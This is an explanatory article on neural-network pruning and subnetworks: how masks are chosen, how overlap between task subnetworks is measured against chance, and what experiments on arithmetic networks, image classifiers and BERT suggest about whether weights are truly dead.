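# How different learned behaviours use different subnetworks of a large model, and whether any of its weights are dead weight

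## What a subnetwork is, and what it would mean for weights to be dead

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network does well on its examples. Large language models have billions of them. Researchers have found since the 1980s that a trained network can often lose a large share of its weights and still score about as well as before. Setting chosen weights to zero is called pruning. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) pruned 60% of the 175 billion weights in the language model OPT-175B, or more than 100 billion, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better) hardly rose.

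The 100 billion weights may still be useful despite that result. Perplexity averages over a great deal of ordinary text, so a weight that matters only for long division may barely change it. A set of weights is dead only if removing all of it at once leaves every behaviour of the model intact. Nobody can test every behaviour, so in practice researchers compare the weights that different tasks need and see how much they overlap. Some argue that no single set can be removed without harming some task. An older idea, the lottery ticket hypothesis, holds that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone.

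### Weights, masks and sparsity

A network is built from units. Each unit receives a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative sums with zero. A layer is a group of units that all read the same inputs, so its weights fit in a grid, the weight matrix, with one row for each unit and one column for each input. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has about 16.8 million weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that such layers hold around 99% of all weights in the LLaMA family of language models.

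A mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the grid of weights. Multiplying the two grids entry by entry keeps a weight where the mask has a one and sets it to zero where the mask has a zero. For example, the mask 1, 1, 0, 1 turns a unit's weights of 0.5, −2, 0.1 and 1 into 0.5, −2, 0 and 1. What remains of the network is called a subnetwork, and the share of weights at zero is its sparsity, which is 25% in this example. The original model is called the dense model.

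The weights in a subnetwork are usually scattered through all the layers of the model rather than grouped in one compact region. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so two tasks can end up with different masks for uninteresting reasons. This causes much of the difficulty in the field.

### How pruning methods choose

In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the network's error when that weight is deleted. Measuring it directly means deleting the weights one at a time and retesting the network after each deletion. They ruled this out as too laborious for a network of about 2,600 weights, and it is infeasible for a language model. Practical methods rank the weights by an estimate that takes less computation, then remove the lowest-ranked ones.

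The crudest estimate of a weight's importance is its magnitude, so magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. This needs no data, but a small weight can carry a large signal if its input is large. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.5 and 1, and their inputs have typical sizes of 10 and 1. The products are 5 and 1, but magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.5 first, and with it most of the unit's output. This situation is common in language models, where, as Sun and colleagues note, a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest.

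Their own method, Wanda, scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input. The size is the square root of the summed squares of that input over a small sample of text, called the calibration data. In the example, Wanda removes the weight of 1. It compares weights only within a row, so every unit loses the same share of its inputs. They found that this worked better for language models than ranking all the weights in a layer together, but it didn't help for image classifiers.

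Another score multiplies the weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (the error that training reduces) changes as the weight changes. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derived this score by letting each mask entry vary continuously between 0 and 1 and finding how fast the loss changes as the entry decreases from 1. By the chain rule, this rate is the weight times its gradient, which can be computed for every weight with one forward and one backward pass through the network. *SNIP* ignored the sign of the score and pruned before training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the score to trained language models and kept the sign, which separates weights that make a given answer more likely from those that make it less likely.

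At the end of training, the gradient of the overall loss is close to zero, which makes this score less useful. Le Cun and colleagues therefore dropped the gradient and used the curvature of the loss instead. The gradient on a narrow set of texts need not be close to zero, so the score is better for finding the weights behind one behaviour than for finding weights that no behaviour depends on.

SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes. It works on one layer at a time and aims to keep the layer's output on the calibration text close to the original. For each weight w, it computes the error that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the other weights, which is w² divided by the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹, where H is a matrix that records how the layer's inputs vary together. It removes the weights for which this error is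 small. Suppose two inputs always carry the same value x and both have a weight of 1, so the unit's sum is 2x. If half the weights must be removed, Wanda deletes one and the sum falls to x, whereas SparseGPT also raises the other to about 2, which keeps the sum close to 2x.

How many weights look superfluous depends heavily on the choice of score. On OPT-175B, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%, whereas SparseGPT reached 60%. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. On the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, Wanda lowered the average only from 67.0% to 66.7%. Whether a model can spare half its weights therefore depends on the model, the score and the tests, and for Wanda and SparseGPT it also depends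 on the calibration text. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which still uses magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT as its three pruners, treats that text as a main variable.

Wanda finds a subnetwork of the original model, but SparseGPT strictly does not, because it changes the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. These changes may move a function into weights that did not have it before, so the pruned network's performance may not show which weights the dense model was using.

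### Removable alone, removable together

Suppose a unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 0.5. It has two inputs and two weights, all equal to 1, so the sum is 2. Deleting either weight lowers the sum to 1 and the unit still fires, but deleting both lowers it to 0 and the unit stops firing.

Each weight here is sufficient, because the unit fires with that weight alone. Neither is necessary on its own, but the unit needs at least one of them. Someone who tested the weights one at a time would list both as harmless to remove, yet removing both would break the unit. Weights that can be removed individually therefore can't always be removed together. The network has one spare weight, but there is no fact about which one it is. If the threshold were raised to 1.5, both weights would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

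Engineers call these two arrangements an OR gate and an AND gate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses them to make the same point about larger parts of a model, that evidence that a part is sufficient for a behaviour does not imply that it is necessary, or vice versa. Real language models also contain OR gates. When researchers disable an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) that copies a name into the answer, a previously idle backup head can start copying it instead. The paper cites one estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually enough to notice, but a researcher who took it to be the head's whole effect would badly underestimate the head's importance.

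Early pruning research also had to deal with interactions between weights. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that the harm from deleting several weights equals the sum of the harms from deleting each one alone. In their digit-reading network, this prediction held for roughly the first 800 of 2,578 deletions, about 30%. After that, the actual error rose above the prediction, partly because interactions between the deleted weights had begun to matter. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, by Hassibi and Stork, accounted for these interactions and gave a rule for adjusting the remaining weights, which SparseGPT later scaled up. Hassibi and Stork tested their method on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning and Le Cun and colleagues' 1989 method each removed a weight the network needed, and retraining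 could not restore its performance. Hassibi and Stork's method removed a third weight and adjusted the other eight, and the error stayed at zero.

When a model has redundancy of the OR kind, more than one set of weights can count as the weights behind a behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies circuits, the components and connections that carry out one specific behaviour. It shows that the smallest circuit able to perform the behaviour contains every input of each AND gate but only one input, any one, of each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every input of each OR gate and any one input of each AND gate. Two searches for the same behaviour can therefore return different circuits that are both correct. Common search methods are also poor at finding the spare inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit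 Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a one-layer model with a built-in OR gate, on which none of the three methods tested recovered both inputs.

In a language model, the set of weights necessary for a behaviour can be far smaller than a subnetwork sufficient to produce it. Orgad and colleagues identify a tiny set of weights whose removal sharply reduces harmful answers, but they state that this shows only that the weights are necessary. Zeroing all the other weights makes the model collapse, because any answer also needs the weights that produce grammatical text.

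### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of overlap between two masks is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity. It is the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. IoU is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that keep no weights in common.

Unrelated masks still overlap by chance, so they score above 0. If two masks each keep a random share k of the weights, independently of each other, a given weight is in both with probability k². It is in at least one with probability 2k − k², where subtracting k² avoids counting the shared weights twice. Dividing the first probability by the second gives k/(2 − k).

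Some studies instead report the share of one mask's weights that also appear in the other. The share expected by chance is k, because the second mask keeps a share k of all the weights and would keep the same share of the first mask's weights if the masks were unrelated.

| Share of weights kept, k | Sparsity | IoU by chance | Share of one mask found in the other, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
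| 0.4 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If two tasks "share half their weights" at 50% sparsity, meaning that half of the weights in one mask are also in the other, the overlap is no more than expected by chance. An IoU of one half at the same sparsity would be well above chance.

The overlap expected by chance can also be higher than the table shows. The formula assumes that the kept weights are spread evenly, but some methods keep far more in certain layers than in others. If both masks keep 70% of one half of the network and 10% of the other half, they still keep 40% overall, but random masks of that shape have an IoU of 0.45 instead of 0.25. The pruning score can also raise the overlap. Magnitude pruning uses no task data, so it yields the same mask for every task and an IoU of exactly 1. Wanda's score contains the same factor |w| whatever the text, and that alone will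 make two Wanda masks overlap to some extent.

Masks of unequal size need another measure. Suppose an easy task keeps 10% of the weights and a hard one keeps 40%, and the hard task's mask contains all of the easy one's. Their IoU is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, the same as the chance value for two unrelated masks that each keep 40%. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) therefore also divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. This ratio is 1 whenever one mask lies inside the other. For random masks, it equals the share of weights that the larger mask keeps, which is 0.4 here.

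### How sparse tasks fill a network

A network can need only a small fraction of its weights for each task and still have few weights that no task uses. Suppose each of 20 tasks uses an independent random 10% of the weights. Any one task leaves a given weight unused with probability 0.9, and all 20 leave it unused with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Together the tasks use about 88% of the network, although a researcher who tested only one of them would find that 90% of the weights could be removed. Fifty such tasks would use more than 99%.

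The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all 20 tasks used the same weights, the total would stay at 10%. If no two tasks shared any weights, ten tasks would use the whole network.

Csordás and colleagues observed something like the last case. They trained a network on a series of tasks made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. After every task they froze the weights in use and reset the free ones. The first layer could be relearned each time to undo the shuffle, so later tasks could in principle have reused all the other layers, but they reused less than 20% while free weights remained. Sharing rose only once a layer was full, and the small output layer filled up first. This procedure gives each new task a supply of fresh weights, which a model that learns everything at once does not have. The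 result is therefore evidence that networks can fill up this way, but weaker evidence that language models do.

### Why two tasks have different masks

Suppose the masks for two tasks overlap only a little more than they would by chance. The tasks may depend on partly separate weights. The sets of weights may instead be nested, so that the harder task uses all the weights of the easier one and some more. Or each task may have many interchangeable sets of weights, and the pruning method happened to find different ones. Only the first explanation implies that each task needs some weights the other can spare. If the sets are interchangeable, we can learn almost nothing about the tasks from the low overlap.

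IoU can be misleading when weights are interchangeable, as they are in the threshold unit. Suppose two tasks both depend on that unit, but one task's mask keeps the first weight and the other's keeps the second. The IoU is 0, even though the tasks use the same mechanism in the same way.

Removing weights from the dense model can distinguish these explanations, even though measuring overlap cannot. The test is to remove the weights that only the first task's mask keeps, measure performance on both tasks, restore the weights, and then do the same for the second task. If the tasks use partly separate weights, each removal hurts its own task and largely spares the other. If the easier task's weights are nested within the harder task's, removing the harder task's extra weights hurts only the harder task. The easier task has no weights of its own, and removing the ones it needs hurts both tasks.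 If the sets are interchangeable, both removals may do little damage, because the dense model still contains the alternatives. The test must start from the dense model because removing a weight from a subnetwork that has already lost the alternatives will hurt in all three cases.

The removal should also spare the weights that both masks keep. Csordás and colleagues point out that their version of the test, which removes every weight a task's mask keeps, works only when the two sets of weights don't overlap, since otherwise it also removes the weights the tasks share. Before pruning, Orgad and colleagues exclude the weights that rank high for ordinary tasks. As a control, they remove a random set of weights of matching magnitude, which does not reproduce the effect. Without that control, damage might only mean that removing that many weights of that size harms the model.

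The other check is same-task overlap, which compares two masks found for the same task using different random seeds or different samples of its data. This is a more useful baseline than chance. An IoU of 0.30 between two tasks suggests a real difference if two masks for the same task reach 0.90, but is very little evidence of one if they reach only 0.32. Csordás and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers. They froze the trained weights and learned the mask, with a penalty that encouraged it to remove unneeded weights. Across 100 comparisons, two masks for the same pair of image classes had a mean IoU of 93.26%, and they note that redundant sets of weights would lower this figure.

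High agreement between two searches does not prove that only one set of weights can perform the task. Each of their searches began with every weight very likely to be kept, and two searches from the same starting point may find the same set even if others exist. A method with no randomness, such as Wanda, produces the same mask every time it is run on the same text, so repeating it gives no evidence about whether other sets exist. Low agreement is more informative because it shows that different sets can perform the task, provided that both masks preserve performance on it.

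## Small networks trained on two tasks: addition and multiplication

An experimenter training a small network can choose its two tasks and know in advance how similar they are. Csordás and colleagues trained some networks to add and to multiply, to test whether different operations use different weights. They trained others to do the same addition in two places, to test whether the network would use the same weights for both.

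### Learning a mask by gradient descent

The experiment starts with a network trained on both operations until it makes almost no mistakes. Its weights are then frozen. The search for an addition subnetwork gives every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. At each training step, the program uses these probabilities to draw a random mask and runs the masked network on addition examples. It then raises the probability for weights that reduce the error when kept and lowers it for those that increase the error. After 20,000 steps, the final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. Nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 by then, so the exact cut-off barely affects which weights are kept.

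Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly, but a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. The method therefore computes a number between 0 and 1 from the weight's probability and some random noise, then rounds it. The network runs with the rounded number, while the gradient calculation ignores the rounding. This approximation is called a straight-through estimator. Skipping the rounding altogether would be simpler, but an entry of 0.3 would then shrink a weight instead of keeping or removing it, which could change what the network computes.

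*SNIP* computes the gradient for each mask entry once. Mask training computes the same gradient thousands of times while the other entries change, so it can adjust when removing one weight makes another more important.

Training on the error alone does not push useless weights out of the mask. Csordás and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes down every weight's probability of being kept with equal force, so only weights that reduce the error enough stay in. If the penalty is too weak, useless weights stay in both tasks' masks and make the tasks appear to share more than they do, but too strong a penalty removes weights the task needs. To set its strength, they trained a mask on the full problem, raised the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowered it until the masked network kept, for example, more than 95% of its original accuracy.

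The penalty also makes a mask tend to keep only one of two interchangeable weights, because keeping both costs more.

### Addition and multiplication in one network

The network receives two two-digit numbers and a signal for which operation to perform, and must output the last two digits of the sum or product. Both operations use the same input and output units. Csordás and colleagues tested a feedforward network, which passes its input through five layers of 2,000 units, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next.

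In both, the two masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the layers between. Multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which limits the IoU to about 0.26 (1/3.8), even if every addition weight were also a multiplication weight.

Each mask fully preserved accuracy on its own operation and reduced accuracy on the other to 3% or less, where guessing would score 1%. Given a multiplication problem with only its addition weights, the feedforward network tended to output the sum despite the signal to multiply. The LSTM tended to output a number that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

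To test whether the weights were also necessary, the researchers inverted each mask, removing the weights it had kept and restoring the rest. Without addition's weights, the feedforward network's accuracy was 69% on multiplication but only 13% on addition. Without multiplication's weights, its accuracy was 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. In the LSTM, either removal reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less.

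Partial overlap between the two operations' weights seems the most likely explanation of these figures. If the operations used separate weights, addition would have survived the loss of multiplication's weights. If multiplication used all of addition's weights, removing them should have hurt multiplication in the feedforward network more than it did, unless multiplication had spare weights. This is uncertain because the inverted masks also remove the shared weights, and multiplication's mask removes far more weights in total.

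The amount of sharing also depended on the size of the network. Three hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units are enough to solve the task, but the share of addition's weights that multiplication also used kept changing as the researchers enlarged the network beyond that size. Networks too small to learn their task well tend to share more. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the accuracy lost after removing weights, and they advise drawing conclusions from overlap only when it is far from a clear reference value.

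### The same addition done twice

In the other arithmetic experiment, the network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. Both pairs used the same range of numbers, but each had its own input and output units. A single adder would have been enough if the network could send both pairs through it. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so the two additions never needed the same units at once.

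The masks for the two additions shared few weights. The table gives the accuracy after removing all the weights in one task's mask.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% (multiplication) |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% (addition) |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% (multiplication) |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% (addition) |
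| Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% (c + d) |
| Feedforward | c + d | 21% | 92% (a + b) |
| LSTM | a + b | 2% | 100% (c + d) |
| LSTM | c + d | 2% | 99% (a + b) |

Two identical additions were thus easier to separate than an addition and a multiplication. The masks depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on which operation the network performed.

A method that could not detect sharing would give the same result, so the researchers built a network that had to share weights. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, making the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. Mask training then found almost complete sharing in those layers.

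The hidden weights in a mask are not the only ones that can do the addition. When the researchers inverted a mask only in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers whole, the network scored around 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. When they also restricted the input and output layers to the weights in a mask for the full task, the feedforward network's accuracy on the removed addition fell to 7% or 8%. The alternative hidden weights therefore need input or output connections that the full-task mask removes. Csordás and colleagues could not explain this behaviour, but it means the low accuracies in the table overstate how much the whole network depends on one set of hidden weights.

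### Specialising without reusing

Csordás and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often group together as modularity. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it performs the same function with the same weights each time. Their arithmetic networks specialised to some extent but hardly reused weights. One test used addition and multiplication with shared inputs and outputs, which favours sharing weights. Another used two additions with separate inputs and outputs, which favours separate weights. Weight sharing went at least partly against the similarity of the operations, since addition and multiplication shared weights near the network's inputs and outputs while the two additions shared almost none.

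They suggest that learning a second adder may be easier than learning to route numbers to the first one without altering them. To use one adder for both pairs, the network must bring c and d to the place where a and b normally arrive, in the same numerical form, and then send the answer to a different set of outputs. In a standard network, only the weights can move information, and the same weights also transform it. Attention helps only partly. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can apply the same layer to several positions at once, but to compute a × b × c it must finish the first multiplication before starting the second, which therefore takes place in a later layer with different weights.

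In the experiment with shuffled MNIST digits, the network reused few weights until a layer was full, which supports this account. But the later layers shared far more weights when the researchers started each new mask with a probability of 0.88 for weights already in use and about 0.27 for free ones. Setting the probabilities this way requires knowing in advance which weights will be useful, and that information isn't available in ordinary training.

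A network with enough room can hold multiple copies of a skill. In *The Multiple Subnetwork Hypothesis*, Renn, Sotnek and colleagues (2022) divided an image classifier into five non-overlapping sets, each with 20% of the weights. They trained each set separately to recognise clothing in the Fashion-MNIST collection. All five reached 90% to 92% accuracy, compared with 92% for a network that used all its weights. This shows that two masks for the same task can both work with an IoU of 0. Because the researchers imposed the division, it is not evidence that networks divide themselves this way.

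### Weights for one class and for harder questions

Image classifiers are a harder test of specialisation, because different classes of object share edges, colours and textures. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then ten more, each with one class left out of the examples. They kept the output layer's mask from the full task so the connections to the missing class remained. In a simple network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60%, depending on the class, while the other nine lost little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the fall reached almost 100%.

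When the weights for aeroplanes were removed, the network tended to call aeroplanes birds or ships, which often have a similar blue background. Removing the weights for trucks or cars likewise made it mistake one for the other. So each class seems to depend on some weights of its own as well as shared ones. The size of the effect is less certain, because the mask was trained on examples without aeroplanes. "Aeroplane" was therefore always a wrong answer, and training rewarded the removal of weights that favour it, even if another class makes some use of them.

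The same researchers also trained transformers on questions from the Mathematics Dataset, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. Each network learned one type of question at all levels of difficulty. A mask trained only on easy questions did consistently worse on hard ones, although the same mathematical rules apply to both. Csordás and colleagues take this as another failure to reuse a general method. But the result would be the same if the network used every weight in the easy mask for hard questions, plus some others. The test shows that the network needs weights outside the easy mask to answer hard questions, but not how many of the weights inside it are also used. The size of the drop in performance is hard to interpret too, because the hard questions include some easy ones.

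### Finding the parts of a single task

A network that doesn't reuse an adder across two inputs might still divide one task into steps. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested for this property, which they call structural compositionality. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images showed a shape inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke at least one of these conditions. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" as separate steps or learn the combination as a single template.

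After training, the researchers searched the frozen network for a subnetwork that responded to "inside" but not "touching", and another that did the reverse. They then removed each subnetwork from the full model. If the two steps are separate, removing the weights for "inside" should harm that judgement more than the one for "touching". They tested two image classifiers and a four-layer version of the language model BERT, which had to find the sentence with a grammatical mismatch, such as a singular subject with a plural verb.

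The subnetworks always did significantly better on their own step, but removing them gave more mixed results. In ResNet50, one of the image classifiers, a model was trained to judge whether shapes touched and how many there were. Removing the weights for "touching" had the expected selective effect, but removing the weights for number did not. Training masks on networks with random weights also produced subnetworks that could do a single step, so finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence of how the trained model works. Removing these subnetworks from the random networks did not produce the selective pattern, but three of the six ResNet50 results were not significantly different from the random ones.

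In one of the models with clear removal results, Lepori and colleagues found that masks from repeated searches for the same step overlapped relatively highly, while masks for different steps overlapped little, so noise from the search alone does not explain the low overlap between steps in that model. Repeated searches may agree less in other models. In one ResNet50, three searches for the number step kept about 226,000, 685,000 and 219,000 weights. Even if the smallest of these masks lay entirely inside the largest, their IoU would be only 219/685, or about 0.32.

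Their search also favoured separation, because for each model and step they tried several settings, including which layers to mask, and chose the one with the most selective removal effect on validation examples. They reported results on separate test examples, so the effects are not simply due to chance in the selection, but they describe the most separable subnetwork the search found rather than a typical one. Starting from pretrained weights made BERT's subnetworks separate more reliably but had no clear benefit for the image models.

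These results add to those of Csordás and colleagues without contradicting them. The earlier tests measured whether a mask trained on one set of examples works on another. Lepori and colleagues instead looked for the steps inside a task. They point out that nobody had searched the earlier networks for, say, a general "repeat" operation.

### Training with a penalty on weights

All of these networks were masked after training. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) instead added an L1 penalty during training. This loss term is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives many weights to zero. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 units and learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with each number given as seven bits.

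They scored each weight by deleting it and measuring the change in each rule's output. For each rule, they kept at most the top quarter of the weights in each layer. These subnetworks preserved their rules only partly without the penalty, but with a strong penalty they kept almost all of the full network's accuracy with far fewer weights. Because the method allows up to a quarter of the weights, a smaller subnetwork means that many weights in the top quarter had almost no effect on the rule. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but usually doesn't make them zero, gave larger subnetworks and lower accuracy.

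The modularity score measures how far each selected weight's importance concentrates on a few rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer stayed comparatively unspecialised. Counting multiplication five times as heavily in training improved all five rules and generally enlarged their masks.

The depth pattern Shi and colleagues found partly agrees with the arithmetic results of 2020. Addition and multiplication had the same inputs and outputs, and their subnetworks overlapped most at both ends of the network. The five rules have the same inputs but separate outputs, and their subnetworks overlap near the inputs. The specialisation of the deeper layers may therefore be due as much to the separate outputs as to depth or the penalty, although the penalty clearly strengthens it. The two studies also measure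 accuracy differently. Shi and colleagues count correct bits, so a subnetwork that has lost a rule can still get many bits right.

They also combined the subnetworks to compute a(a + b). They ran the addition subnetwork, rounded its answer to bits, and fed that answer and a into the multiplication subnetwork. With a strong penalty, this was at least as accurate as the full network on that rule, without any retraining. The learned parts can therefore be reused, but the researchers did the routing by hand, and Csordás and colleagues believe ordinary networks struggle to learn that step.

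The method deletes weights one at a time, so it can miss redundant ones, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty also creates much of the separation that the method measures, so the result is weak evidence about models trained without a penalty.

### Skills spread across neurons

Reuse can also appear when learning a skill from scratch is very hard. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on parity, which means determining whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks each used a different four bits, and a composite task used all 16. The composite task was learned by 27 of 40 networks when the training data included the simple tasks, but by none of 40 when it didn't, even after two billion examples.

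The likely reason is that the network computes the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in the next. The simple tasks' weights would then be nested within the composite task's. The inputs don't need to change, which avoids much of the routing problem. But networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, though more slowly, so this two-layer computation cannot be the whole explanation.

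They then trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks and tried to remove one family. They removed whole neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first family's composite task, and briefly retrained the networks. Even after removing as many neurons as they could without losing that task, they could often recover some performance on the other family's composite task. In other networks, the same procedure removed that ability completely. The networks differed only in width and random seed, so a single trained network is poor evidence of how separable two skills are in general.

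Michaud and colleagues also experimented on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They removed the neurons and internal channels that seemed least important for predicting Python code, then retrained the model on Python. Removing neurons and channels at random gave worse results at first, but the difference vanished after enough retraining. In one comparison, when the model pruned by importance had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

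They conclude that the model doesn't have separate groups of Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none they could find with their score. The score is a serious limitation, because its correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for channels, so the "careful" choice of channels was close to random. Retraining, like SparseGPT's adjustments, may also move a skill into other weights.

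Even a perfect measure of which neurons each task uses could miss that the tasks use separate weights. Csordás and colleagues had argued that units are like wires, which two functions may share while using different weights to compute their results. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) raise a different objection in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Suppose one neuron carries A + B and another carries A − B, where A is the signal for one task and B the signal for another. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But half the sum of the two neurons is A and half their difference is B, so removing the sum deletes A and leaves B intact.

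The researchers tested this on recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In one pair of tasks, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus or report which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored how far removing each task's part of the activity harmed that task and spared the other. In networks whose units used the tanh function, dividing the neurons between the tasks scored 0.00, and searching for a better division raised this only to 0.08. Rotating the activity so that each part could be a mixture of neurons scored 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation scored 0.47. Networks that used the softplus function instead scored 0.59 with whole neurons assigned to each task.

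This result shows that tasks can share neurons without being entangled. It is less encouraging for pruning, because Saha and colleagues remove directions in the network's activity, and a single direction can involve every neuron and many weights that also carry other signals. Two tasks can therefore be fully separable in this sense even if each needs every weight the other uses. The evidence is also weaker for the pretrained vision and language models they studied. For those, they checked whether similar inputs, such as sentences with the same meaning or the same grammar, lay close together in each part of the activity. This shows that the information is separable, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

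## BERT: different language tasks, different subnetworks, and spare ones

Most of the networks discussed so far learned their tasks from scratch, but language models usually learn in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of general text, and fine-tuning then trains it briefly on examples of one task. In 2020, researchers usually studied this in BERT, a model with 110 million weights, pretrained to fill in words hidden from a text. Those who looked for subnetworks in BERT took their method from earlier work on small image classifiers.

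### The lottery ticket hypothesis

A heavily pruned network usually learns badly if it is retrained from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that how well it learns depends on its starting weights. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from those same weights, in at most the same number of training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

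To find a winning ticket, they train the full network, remove the smallest weights and reset the rest to their values before training. They then train this subnetwork, keeping the removed weights at zero. Repeating the cycle and pruning a little each time finds smaller winning tickets than pruning once.

In a small network trained on MNIST digits, a winning ticket with 3.6% of the weights still learned as quickly and accurately as the full network. This depended on the ticket's starting weights as well as its mask. When the researchers kept the masks but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once 21% of the weights were left, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% were left.

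The hypothesis concerns what a subnetwork can learn on one task, and the mask that selects the subnetwork comes from training the full network, so it does not imply that the other weights are dead. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, without testing it, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential winning tickets. If so, the winning ticket that pruning finds may be one of many.

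### "Good" and "bad" subnetworks

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, applied the idea to nine tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether its sentiment is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC and QQP) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE). The researchers fine-tuned BERT on each task with five random seeds.

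The researchers pruned the fine-tuned models in two ways. Magnitude pruning removed the smallest individual weights, 10% at a time. Structured pruning removed whole attention heads and whole MLPs, the small feedforward networks that separately process each position in the text. BERT has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Its importance score for structured pruning was like *SNIP*'s, but with one mask entry for each head or MLP instead of each weight. With both methods, they kept pruning as long as the model retained at least 90% of its full score, and called what remained the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the parts they had removed.

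They then reset each subnetwork to BERT's pretrained weights, rather than the random starting weights of the original hypothesis, and fine-tuned it again. The table gives some of the scores after retraining. These are accuracies, except on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task scored by correlation.

| Task | Full model | Good heads and MLPs | Bad heads and MLPs | Good single weights | Bad single weights |
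|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

On MNLI and SST-2, the bad heads and MLPs learned the task about as well as the good ones. If only one set of heads and MLPs could support MNLI, a model without many of them should have done much worse. This result therefore favours interchangeable sets over separate ones, at least for whole heads and MLPs. Single weights gave a different result, probably because magnitude pruning leaves the bad subnetwork with the smallest weights in the model, which carry little signal. (The Junk DNA hypothesis later challenged the idea that harder tasks can spare small weights.)

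Most of the bad subnetworks also contained some good parts. When a good subnetwork kept more than half the model, as most did, there were too few rejected parts to make a bad subnetwork of the same size, so the researchers added a random sample of good parts. If the good subnetwork has 60% of the model, for example, a third of the bad one must come from it.

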